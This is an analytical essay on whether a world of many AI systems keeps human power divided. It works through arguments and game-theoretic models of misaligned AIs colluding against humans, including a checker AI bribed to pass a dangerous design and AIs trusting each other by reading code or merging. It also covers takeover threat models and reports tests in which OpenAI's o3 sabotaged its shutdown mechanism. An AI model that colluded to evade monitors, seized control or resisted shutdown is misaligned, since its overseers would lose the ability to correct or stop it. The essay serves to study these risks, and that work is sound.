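# Whether a World of Many AI Systems Is a World of Many Human Powers

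## What it means to have many AI systems or many human centres of power

In international relations, polarity is how power is distributed among states. A world with one dominant state is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the term to ask whether one very capable AI will outgrow every rival and shape the future, or whether several of roughly equal strength will shape it.

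The number of AI systems does not settle whether power stays divided among people. Many people find the prospect of many competing AIs reassuring, usually because of a partly unstated inference that if no single AI can take over, governments, companies and citizens will go on checking one another much as they do now, each with AIs of its own. It is nearly true by definition that no single AI can take over while many compete, but the inference goes from that claim about AIs to a conclusion about people.

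*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives an unusually explicit argument for preferring many AIs to one. It counts only superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people. Suppose that one new AI in ten has values aligned with humanity's. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it is on humanity's side. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be humanity's advocates. The paper adds that humans might keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition even if most of the AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims the people they work for did not intend and would not accept. It grants that long wars between AIs could kill bystanders, but tentatively concludes that many AIs are safer than one because humans are less likely to lose power.

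This argument treats humanity as a single party with a single interest, so it gives no reason to think that power will stay divided among humans. The formal model that follows it also assumes that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. The ten percent calculation depends heavily on what counts as one AI.

### How many AIs are there?

In this report, an AI system is a running AI that acts on its own inputs, so a million copies of one model, each working on a different user's task, are a million AI systems. A model family is everything that descends from the same base training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data) by one developer. A system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it follows and on whose behalf it acts.

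Suppose a million copies of AI systems are running. They come from five families owned by three companies, and one government has the legal power to command all three companies.

| What one counts | Number | What the number bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | How much work AIs can do at once |
| Model families | 5 | How many separately trained sets of habits and flaws exist |
| Owners | 3 | How many boards can retrain the systems or switch them off |
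| Governments with command over the owners | 1 | Who has the last word, if it chooses to use it |

All four numbers are correct, but someone who hears only that "there are a million AIs" will picture a much more plural world than someone who hears about the government. We could also count developers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), thousands of other people can run copies that the developer no longer controls.

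The choice of unit also changes the argument about safety. If each of the million copies independently had a ten percent chance of being aligned, about a hundred thousand of them would almost certainly be aligned. But copies in the same family went through the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in all. If the five families are treated as the independent draws instead, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, none of the million systems is aligned. If the three companies also use similar data and methods, the five draws are not independent either, and the chance falls back towards the ten percent for a single AI. Experiments are needed to determine how similar models from different developers are.

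The relative size of the families also matters. Suppose one of five families accounts for 90 percent of the copies and the other four for 2.5 percent each. A common measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives an effective number of 1.2 families, so it would be hard to call that world multipolar.

The counting problem also arises in law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and send out many cheap open-source agents, and one of the AIs breaks into a defence contractor's network. Are the assistant and its copies one agent or eighteen? *How to Count AIs* proposes sorting AIs by their goals and illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two people if each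 cares only for herself, but as one if both are content whenever either gets what she wants, because punishing one of them would then deter nobody.

The same rule suits questions of power, where a thousand copies that care about a shared result, but not about which of them achieves it, are one party. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour such groups among software emulations of human brains, with copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He was writing about emulated people, so his argument applies to today's models only by analogy.

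There is little direct evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. They may be right, but only o3 showed the first effect, and a change of wording can shift a model's behaviour for many reasons.

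### Unipolar, multipolar and the singleton

The unipolar extreme is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

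Bostrom is explicit that a "single agency" need not be a single agent. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. It can also arise without a ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have joined and can check on each other, the holdouts do better by joining too. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society, that society is a singleton. Bostrom's definition plainly covers coalitions in the ordinary sense of parties that act together and divide the gains, though he does not speak of them. "Unipolar" therefore means that there is one dominant decision-maker, which may be a single agent or a coalition that acts as one.

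Looser definitions are common. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines a scenario as multipolar when no single AI or agent takes over the world. Three AIs that ruled the world jointly under a firm pact could count as multipolar by that definition, but would be a singleton by Bostrom's.

The disagreement is sharpest over AIs that combine. In a merger, two or more AIs hand their resources to one successor that serves a weighted mix of their aims, so only one AI remains. AIs that stay separate and keep a bargain are harder to classify. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, divides possible futures into those with one AI in control of everything and those with many AIs of roughly equal power. He puts the scenario *AI 2027* in the first group, including a version in which the leading American AI forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and the two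 split the world between them.

Two commenters under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* debated what makes a world with many AIs multipolar. One would call it multipolar whenever the AIs have appreciably different values, unless they unify into one compromise agent. The other would ask whether the AIs could seriously come into conflict, and would count AIs that reliably cooperate as one. The first commenter conceded that much depends on the level of analysis, since the United States is a single actor in diplomacy and also 330 million people.

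The second usage is better for a question about human power. People benefit from having many AIs because if one refuses to help or threatens them, another may help. A pact among the AIs to deal with humans jointly removes that alternative, even if the members differ on everything else. A pact on a narrower matter, such as who may use which data centre, would not necessarily do so. So a world is multipolar among AIs when several AI systems have comparable power and different aims, none can dominate the rest, and they have not formed a coalition that acts as one.

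### Counting the humans

A centre of power is a person, group or institution that can pursue its own aims and resist the others without their permission. A company with a million subscribers has therefore not created a million centres of power if it can close any account at will. A world is multipolar among humans when it has several such centres and none can dominate the rest.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a "multipolar, human-driven world" as one where a diversity of people and human institutions hold power, and no single actor could act with impunity if everyone else united against it. The world stayed multipolar by that standard even during America's "unipolar moment" after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations could still check the United States. This standard is lenient. A world would still count as multipolar if one power could beat any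 single rival but not all of them together, which might not reassure that power's neighbours.

Other writers put humans and machines on one scale. The scale in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* runs from a single superintelligence under one global authority to a diverse network of AI agents, humans and hybrids. Such a scale has no place for a world with many AIs and one human authority. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with one AI facing one unified human authority and relaxing each assumption separately. Adding AIs allows machines to collude or compete, while adding human decision-makers allows a race among people.

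The cleanest scheme is an older one from Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, and sort cases by whether one or several human stakeholders delegate to one or several AI systems. A "single" stakeholder may be an institution, if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. They say it is an open question when an institution meets that test. They also use "AI system" more broadly than the sense above, to mean any collection of automated decision-making units. Counting centres of power instead of stakeholders gives four combinations.

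The simplest case is one human power with one AI, where a government owns the only advanced model and bans the rest. The imagined world of the five families becomes a case of one human power with many AIs once its government takes command of the three companies. A ruler might even want many AIs. One commenter on the Yudkowsky discussion compares AIs that monitor each other to the "coup-proofing" of armies, and an autocrat could use this method as readily as a democracy could.

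Many human powers with one AI can mean a single system that several states govern jointly, or one model family whose copies serve many independent principals. Two rival banks, or the two sides in an election, may rent copies of the same model, and each copy may work loyally for its own client against the other. Human power can therefore stay divided even if only one model family exists, as long as the owner does not exploit its position. The arrangement is also fragile because one fault can affect every client at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) connects this danger with the dominance of three companies in the business market.

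People who find the prospect of many AI systems reassuring have in mind a world that also has many human powers, in which several states or alliances each train their own models and run them on their own computers.

Critch and Krueger expect pressure towards this last case. Outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors have strong incentives to reproduce what they see. These incentives are plausible, but they don't establish the outcome. Outsiders who want a share of control may not get one, and customers who buy access to a copy do so on the seller's terms.

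### What the inference needs

Having many AI systems would lead to many human centres of power only if four conditions hold. The following sections test these conditions. Human power might stay divided even if the conditions fail, for example because of nuclear weapons or geography, but then the number of AI systems would not be the reason.

The first condition is that the AIs do not act as one. They might act as one because they merged, formed an alliance, or had the same aims from the start. An alliance could be easier to sustain if the AIs could examine each other's code or weights to predict whether the others would keep an agreement.

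Second, each AI has to serve its principal. Misaligned AIs could balance one another's power perfectly without any human taking part.

The principals must also be independent of each other. In the imagined world, the three owners stop being three centres of power once the government issues its order, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

Finally, humans need to keep their leverage, meaning the work, resources, consent or force that they can give or withhold and that others need or fear. Bales lists the "systemic disempowerment of humanity" alongside AI takeover and extreme concentration of power as a worry, and it is distinct from both. A state whose AIs do the work, fund the budget and staff the army may obey its own laws and still have little reason to listen to its citizens.

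## The argument that rival AIs would ally and leave humans out

People who want to keep several powerful AIs under control often propose having them watch one another. Yudkowsky (2022), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed this proposal in *AGI ruin* among many plans he expected to fail. In the version on MIRI's website, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different aims, plus humanity, and thinks the obvious outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humans. He adds that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even when people believe they are playing its members against each other.

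His example has two AIs. One designs tiny machines and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples. The other checks the designs for hidden dangers and secretly wants paperclips. The people in charge hope that the checker will report a dangerous design, since it gains nothing from staples. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it does better by staying silent than by reporting the design. The designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips.

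Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Several AIs are much more capable than people. All of them are misaligned, and their aims differ.
2. As long as humans hold power, they may switch an AI off, retrain it or build new rivals to it.
3. Each AI would rather have a share of a world that humans no longer control than live with that danger.
4. The AIs can find a division that all of them accept, and each can count on the others to keep to it.
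5. Humans can't join the deal, because the AIs can't count on them in the same way and don't need them.
6. The AIs therefore take power from humans and divide the world.

The AIs can leave humans out while remaining rivals. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, once asked Yudkowsky on Twitter why a balance of power between AIs could not keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that there would be a balance among the AIs, but that humans would have no part in it. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises the same worry, that AIs might deal with each other by voluntary agreement, with checks and balances, and still rule humans as an unchecked government.

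### Why rivals can both gain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, objected in a debate with Yudkowsky and others that AIs with different aims must be enemies. He called the situation a zero-sum game: each AI wants the universe for its own project, so whatever one takes, the other loses.

In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses always cancel out. More generally, a game is constant-sum if the payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. Two players in such a game have nothing to bargain about. But two AIs that humans might switch off are not in such a game, unless their aims are exact opposites:

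| Outcome | Payoffs to A and B if their aims merely differ | Payoffs to A and B if their aims are exact opposites |
|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| B gets everything | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could end human control and then flip a coin for everything. Each values winning at 1 and being switched off at 0. If their aims merely differ, the flip is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to being switched off. Either would accept much worse odds, since any chance of winning is better than none. If their aims are exact opposites, A values B winning at −1, so the flip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to A, the same as being switched off. A therefore has a reason to team up with B unless B's success is as bad for A as A's own success is good.

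Yudkowsky granted that two AIs with exactly opposite aims might betray each other, but he doubted that anyone could produce such a pair with current training methods. Cannell replied that inverting a goal is easy, since developers could just ask for few paperclips instead of many. He is right that the opposite goal is easy to write down, but the argument concerns misaligned AIs, whose developers have already failed to give them the intended goals. Those developers can hardly count on having given one AI the exact opposite of another's aims.

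Cannell also held that only one agent can win in the long run, which rules out the outcome in which everybody loses. I think this gives too little weight to the other side's point that a war between AIs destroys resources both want, which gives them a reason to settle even if no human can switch anything off.

The comparison with being switched off deserves more suspicion. An AI that works under human control doesn't face certain shutdown. It gets something out of the present arrangement and runs some risk of losing it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* has a formula for this choice in the case of a single AI. The AI earns a reward r at each step, multiplies the value of rewards by a discount factor γ for each step it must wait, and faces a chance p of shutdown at each step. Obeying is then worth

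r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Seizing control costs C once, always succeeds, and is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a chance p = 0.01 per step that humans shut the AI down, obeying is worth about 50r, where r is the reward per step. Seizing control is worth 99r − C, where C is what the AI loses by rebelling, so it rebels if C is below about 49r. If the chance of shutdown is only 0.001 per step, obeying is worth about 91r, and the AI rebels only if C is below about 8r. Whether it rebels therefore depends on how secure it is under human rule and how much it would lose by rebelling. Allies matter here because they could lower C, though the paper proves nothing about several AIs.

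### Agreeing without talking

Human supervisors could try to keep the AIs from communicating. One answer is that they might reach the same agreement without communicating, by predicting how AIs that reason like them will choose.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. But if the players are copies of one program with the same input, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 2 each or 1 each, so each copy should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Later writers developed related ideas into logical decision theories, under which an agent should choose as if it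 were deciding the output of its reasoning procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

The players need not be identical. Say that a player expects the other's choice to match its own with probability q, whichever way it chooses. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.75. An AI might be that confident about another AI. If it can predict a human no better than a coin toss, then q is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2. (Causal decision theorists reject the whole calculation, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.)

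Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argues that superintelligences from different developers would end up reasoning in similar ways, even if they began very differently. This is because every combination of situation and goal has a best action, and better reasoners come closer to finding it. Each AI could then predict the others by examining itself. Each would also realise that if it planned to betray the pact, the others would too, and none would get the benefits of cooperation.

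Humans can't take part because they don't know how the AIs reason and can't simulate it, while the AIs can't infer what a human will decide from what they would decide themselves. Ruthenis compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two are old friends who guess each other's alibi and tell the same story. The third barely knows them, so his story contradicts theirs and he looks guilty, although nobody meant to frame him.

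*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes the claim that AIs that reason similarly will make similar choices. Two AIs can accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still frame a problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. There may also be no single best way to bargain that they would converge on. The best approach depends on the other party, and AIs that have met different partners may have learned different lessons. They may also have to strike their most important bargains well before they are capable enough to converge.

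Even AIs that both want a pact may want different pacts, because dividing the world has no obvious deal the way the prisoner's dilemma does. Suppose two AIs are dividing something worth 1 in total, and a fight would leave each with 0.2. One AI can ask for 0.5, which the other is sure to accept, or it can commit to demanding 0.8 and fighting if the other refuses. If the other gives in with probability s, demanding 0.8 yields 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) on average, which is more than 0.5 whenever s is above 0.5. So if each AI thinks the other will probably back down, both demand 0.8 and they fight. More intelligence doesn't obviously prevent this, because each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

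Yudkowsky has suggested a remedy in which each side starts from the division it considers fair, then offers a series of divisions that are worse for both sides, until the two series meet. The resulting agreement wastes some value but avoids a fight, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that an AI may refuse this procedure if it expects its opponent to back down without it. But it also predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, since fair demands are safer than aggressive ones. Its objections make a pact among AIs less certain but not unlikely.

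### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis finds the decision theory plausible but thinks the argument doesn't need it. He argues more simply that powerful parties negotiate faster and more often with each other than with the weak.

Suppose humans secretly offer an AI a deal against its rival. By the time the humans come back for an answer, the two AIs have exchanged thousands of messages about other business. The AI with the offer has hinted at it to win a concession, and the rival has guessed the rest and made a better offer. Each round of talks lets those present defend their interests, and the humans miss most rounds. Ruthenis sees the same pattern in colonial powers, and in oligarchs who loathe one another yet jointly exploit a country.

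D'Angelo gave Yudkowsky a good counterexample. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, but the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everybody else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building an AI with such scruples is the alignment problem.

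By this point neither man was relying on the speed of negotiation. Frequent contact helps explain who makes the deals, but whether the deals hurt outsiders depends on what the insiders want and what the outsiders can do about it. Designers can also partly control how much contact AIs have. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, argues that collusion is fragile and that people can easily prevent it among diverse AIs with limited communication.

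D'Angelo also asked why the AIs would kill humans when they could stop them from building competitors. He may be right that killing would be unnecessary, and the difference is enormous for the people involved. It matters less for the question of human power, because a group of AIs that can permanently forbid humans to build other AIs already governs them on the most important issue.

### Three parties dividing one pie

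A small example illustrates how much depends on human strength. Two AIs, A and B, and humanity, H, must divide a pie of size 1, and any two of them can impose a division on the third.

No division is stable. If A and B take half each, H can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A now has nothing, so it offers H an even split, which is better for both of them. B is then left with nothing and starts bidding in turn. To stop this, every pair would have to hold at least 1 between them, since otherwise the pair could take the whole pie and both do better. Write a, b and h for the three shares:

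a + b ≥ 1, a + h ≥ 1, b + h ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + h) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available.

Cannell has this situation in mind when he says that, to a misaligned AI, humans are just one more party with different aims. A is as likely to ally with humans against B as with B against humans. Humans aren't guaranteed a share, but nobody can shut them out permanently.

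Now suppose that a deal between the AIs holds with probability 0.9, a deal between an AI and H holds with probability 0.5, and a deal that collapses leaves its members with nothing. An even split with B is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to A. To match that, H must offer A 0.9 of the pie, because 0.5 × 0.9 is also 0.45, and keep only a tenth. B can still outbid H by offering A 0.6, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to A. H can't match that, because even an offer of the entire pie would be worth only 0.5 to A.

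H can still make a better offer, though. By giving A 0.6, B has cut its own expected share to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. H can now offer B 0.75, which is worth 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to B, and keep 0.25. As long as the AIs bargain over their shares, the one that does worse is open to a human offer. But if the probability that human deals hold falls below 0.45, even the whole amount from H is worth less to either AI than an even split with the other. In this example, then, humans have something to offer only if deals with them are at least half as reliable as deals between AIs.

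Finally, suppose H can no longer tip the outcome. A and B can still impose a division together, but neither can overcome the other even with H's help. H is then no use to either AI as an ally, however well it keeps its promises. A and B may haggle or even fight, but neither has any reason to offer H a share. Humans had a place in the first version of the example only because it assumed that any two parties could win.

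### Humanity's friends among the AIs

Cannell's main reply is that the AIs won't all be misaligned. He expects those that care about people, even imperfectly, to form a coalition with humans because they share that concern, while the thoroughly misaligned AIs form a rival alliance of convenience. Partly aligned AIs might even correct each other. If one wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them but increase it, they could compromise by preserving humans as they are.

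Errors can cancel out in this way only if different AIs have different errors and enough of the AIs are aligned. If each of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences independently has the ten percent chance of alignment that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88 percent. But the expected number of aligned AIs is only two, and the chance that they are a majority is less than one in a million.

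Whether two aligned AIs are enough depends on how much strength humans bring to the alliance. Suppose each of the twenty AIs has a strength of 1, humanity has a strength of 10, and the stronger side wins. Humans then need six AIs on their side, for a total of 16 against 14, so they must win over four misaligned AIs in addition to the two aligned ones. If human strength falls to 1, they need ten AIs, eight of them misaligned, and have much less to offer in return.

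Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence through multilateral coalitions. The comparison is fair if humans can still contribute something, as small states do. If humanity had nothing to contribute, it would depend on the goodwill of friendly AIs. It might live well, perhaps on a tenth of the world's resources if the AIs divided them according to strength, but it would not be a centre of power.

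The rest of the paper concerns whether many AIs would survive at all. The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack (AT). The next AI starts later, by a lag (LT), and needs time to prepare a defence (DT). The leader wins outright if

AT < LT + DT.

In one of the paper's examples, a single AI almost certainly takes over when the average times are 6 for the attack, 3 for the defence and 60 for the lag. With an attack time of 30 and a lag of 15, the chance of a single AI taking over is about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will be quicker than defences and that the lag will be longer than the attack time, either of which is enough to produce a single winner. They therefore recommend measures to make it more likely that several AIs survive.

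The same inequality applies to humans. Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare, a rival AI needs 12 days to ready its defences, and humans need 60. The leading AI can beat both. If the rival cuts its time to 8 days, it survives and the world stays multipolar among AIs, but humans still need 60 days. An AI that can't defeat its equals may therefore still be able to defeat people, and it doesn't need an ally to do so if its rival doesn't step in to protect them.

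### Alliances that do not last

Cannell also replies that alliances between misaligned AIs are temporary. One member will eventually become strong enough to overpower the rest, and will do so. Even if the misaligned side wins, it will split into factions that fight until one AI is left.

Even if he is right, a temporary alliance is long enough if it removes humans from power before it breaks up, because the later war won't give that power back. The threat of betrayal helps humans only if the AIs see it coming. Suppose B expects A to destroy it with probability 0.9 once humans are out of the way. If B thinks it has a better than one in ten chance of surviving under human rule, it should protect the humans as a counterweight to A. Unequal AIs with good foresight may therefore be worse allies than equal ones. But this again assumes that humans are strong enough to be a counterweight.

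### Which premises carry the conclusion

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answers the balance-of-power objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He writes that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have AIs, because what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

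Karnofsky supports this with an estimate. It assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to pay for more. The copies could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave mostly well until they see a chance to win together, as discontented populations do before a revolution.

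This is a strong argument that AIs could overpower humans if they joined forces, but Karnofsky openly assumes that they would. The several hundred million AI workers in his scenario are also copies of one model, and whether copies count as one party is a separate question from whether rivals would ally. The AIs also recruit human allies with threats, tricks or honest promises of better treatment, so the sides might not divide neatly into AIs and humans. People who joined the winning side would still depend on the AIs to keep those promises.

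The premise that AIs would ally gets most of the attention in this debate, but the conclusion depends more on the premises about misalignment and human weakness. If a single misaligned AI can overpower humanity and no other AI will defend humans, they lose power whether or not the AIs reach an agreement. If humans can defeat all the misaligned AIs combined, an alliance fails. An alliance decides the outcome only when each AI is too weak to displace humans alone but several could do it together. In that case, humans still have something to offer the AIs, and much depends on whether AIs can rely on each other's promises far more than on human ones. AIs that reason similarly might be able to do this by predicting each other's behavior, but the evidence for that is thin.

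The argument also requires the AIs to be misaligned. AIs that faithfully serve rival principals have no reason to form a pact against humanity, since each would be sacrificing what its own principal wants. The argument leaves open how many people such obedient AIs would serve.

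## Whether AIs could trust each other by inspection or merger

A pact against humans gives each member a reason to break it once the others have done their part. People deal with this problem through courts, reputations and the threat of retaliation. AIs may also be able to inspect each other's code or weights, since an AI is a program and one program can read another. Or they could merge, which would leave no separate parties to break the pact.

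Humans can't open their minds to inspection or merge. If these methods work for AIs, deals between AIs could be much more reliable than deals between AIs and people. In the three-way division of the pie, humanity had nothing to offer once that difference in reliability was large enough.

### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Selfish players who choose independently both defect.

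In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program can read the other's text before it moves. Suppose both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces an agreement. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

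The agreement is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program's code. The comment doesn't change how the program works, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Copies of one model could pass an identity test, but the cooperation that needs explaining is between AIs from rival developers, which would never pass one.

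A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed that each program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. After 20 levels on average, some simulation cooperates outright, and every level above copies it. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against such an opponent, less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

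This fails with a third player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each program then has two others to simulate. Each simulation starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows without end. A coalition of three or more AIs would need a different design.

### Proof instead of identical text

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the identity test with a proof. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code is worded differently or written in different programming languages.

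When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first. This circularity seems as if it should make both searches fail and both programs defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", the system can also prove S itself. Even a sound system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove.

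Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose there is a proof of S. Each FairBot would find this proof that the other will cooperate, and would cooperate too, so S would be true. Anyone can check this reasoning by reading the two programs, so the formal system can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

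The theorem itself may still look like a trick. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline why it holds in this case:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, with the meaning "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Agents that verified Ψ could also verify that they had done so. Putting the two together, they could verify that they will cooperate.
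3. Verifying that they will cooperate makes these agents cooperate. So if they verify Ψ, they cooperate, which is exactly what Ψ asserts. Ψ is therefore true.
4. The first three steps amount to a proof of Ψ. The agents can find this proof, and by Ψ they cooperate.

The original result applied to programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. The 2016 paper on bounded agents extended it to programs that look only at proofs up to a certain length, as any real machine must. This limit can greatly affect what a program does. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

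That program looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Yet if the limit on its proof search is high enough, it defects against a copy of itself. A proof that both copies will defect would make both defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBot would do against itself. After around five minutes to discuss it, about 95 percent wrongly guessed that it would defect. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to whether AIs that can read each other would cooperate. Transparency could even end a truce, if each side had kept the peace only because it knew too little to predict a betrayal.

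Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot, because FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot and with its own copies, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

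PrudentBot is an unpleasant model for relations between AIs and humans. People who can't read an AI's code can't base their first move on it, and if they trust the AI anyway, a program like PrudentBot takes advantage of them. They can still respond after the AI has acted, but only if they keep the power to do so.

### Which agreements inspection allows

Tennenholtz's second theorem shows that inspection does little to determine which outcome players reach. Any outcome of the game is a program equilibrium for some set of programs if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff to which the others, acting together, could hold that player.

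In the prisoner's dilemma, one possible agreement gives each player 2. In another, the first player always cooperates while the second cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player still has no reason to break this agreement, because the other program would respond by defecting, leaving the first player with at most 1.

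When two AIs and humanity divide a pie, any two parties can keep the third from getting anything, so every division is a possible equilibrium. These include equal thirds, half for each AI with nothing for humanity, and a division between one AI and humanity that leaves the other AI with nothing. The theorem covers only cases where one party switches programs at a time. Two parties that switch together can upset any division, as in the endless bidding over the pie. Barasz and colleagues list as unsolved a problem of this kind, in which three agents that can read each other's programs must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split.

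So inspection could hold together a pact of AIs against humans, but it could just as well hold together a pact that includes humans, if they were able to take part.

### One successor instead of two promises

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to work together with two companies in the same position. Companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds the problem of managers and employees pursuing their own interests at the owners' expense.

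Two AIs could also avoid that last problem, because their successor would have no private interests. It would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an AI wants it). The two AIs would only have to check, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed average. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

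AIs that merge still have to bargain, but in a single negotiation over the weights, which can have odd effects. Suppose AIs A and B each value resources in proportion to how much they get, and agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Every unit that the successor spends on A's aims adds 0.6 to the average, and every unit spent on B's adds 0.4, so it spends everything on A's, and B would never accept that deal. The outcome is more reasonable if extra resources matter less to an AI that already has a lot. If each values a share x at √x, the successor with the same weights devotes about 69 percent of the resources to A's aims and 31 percent to B's.

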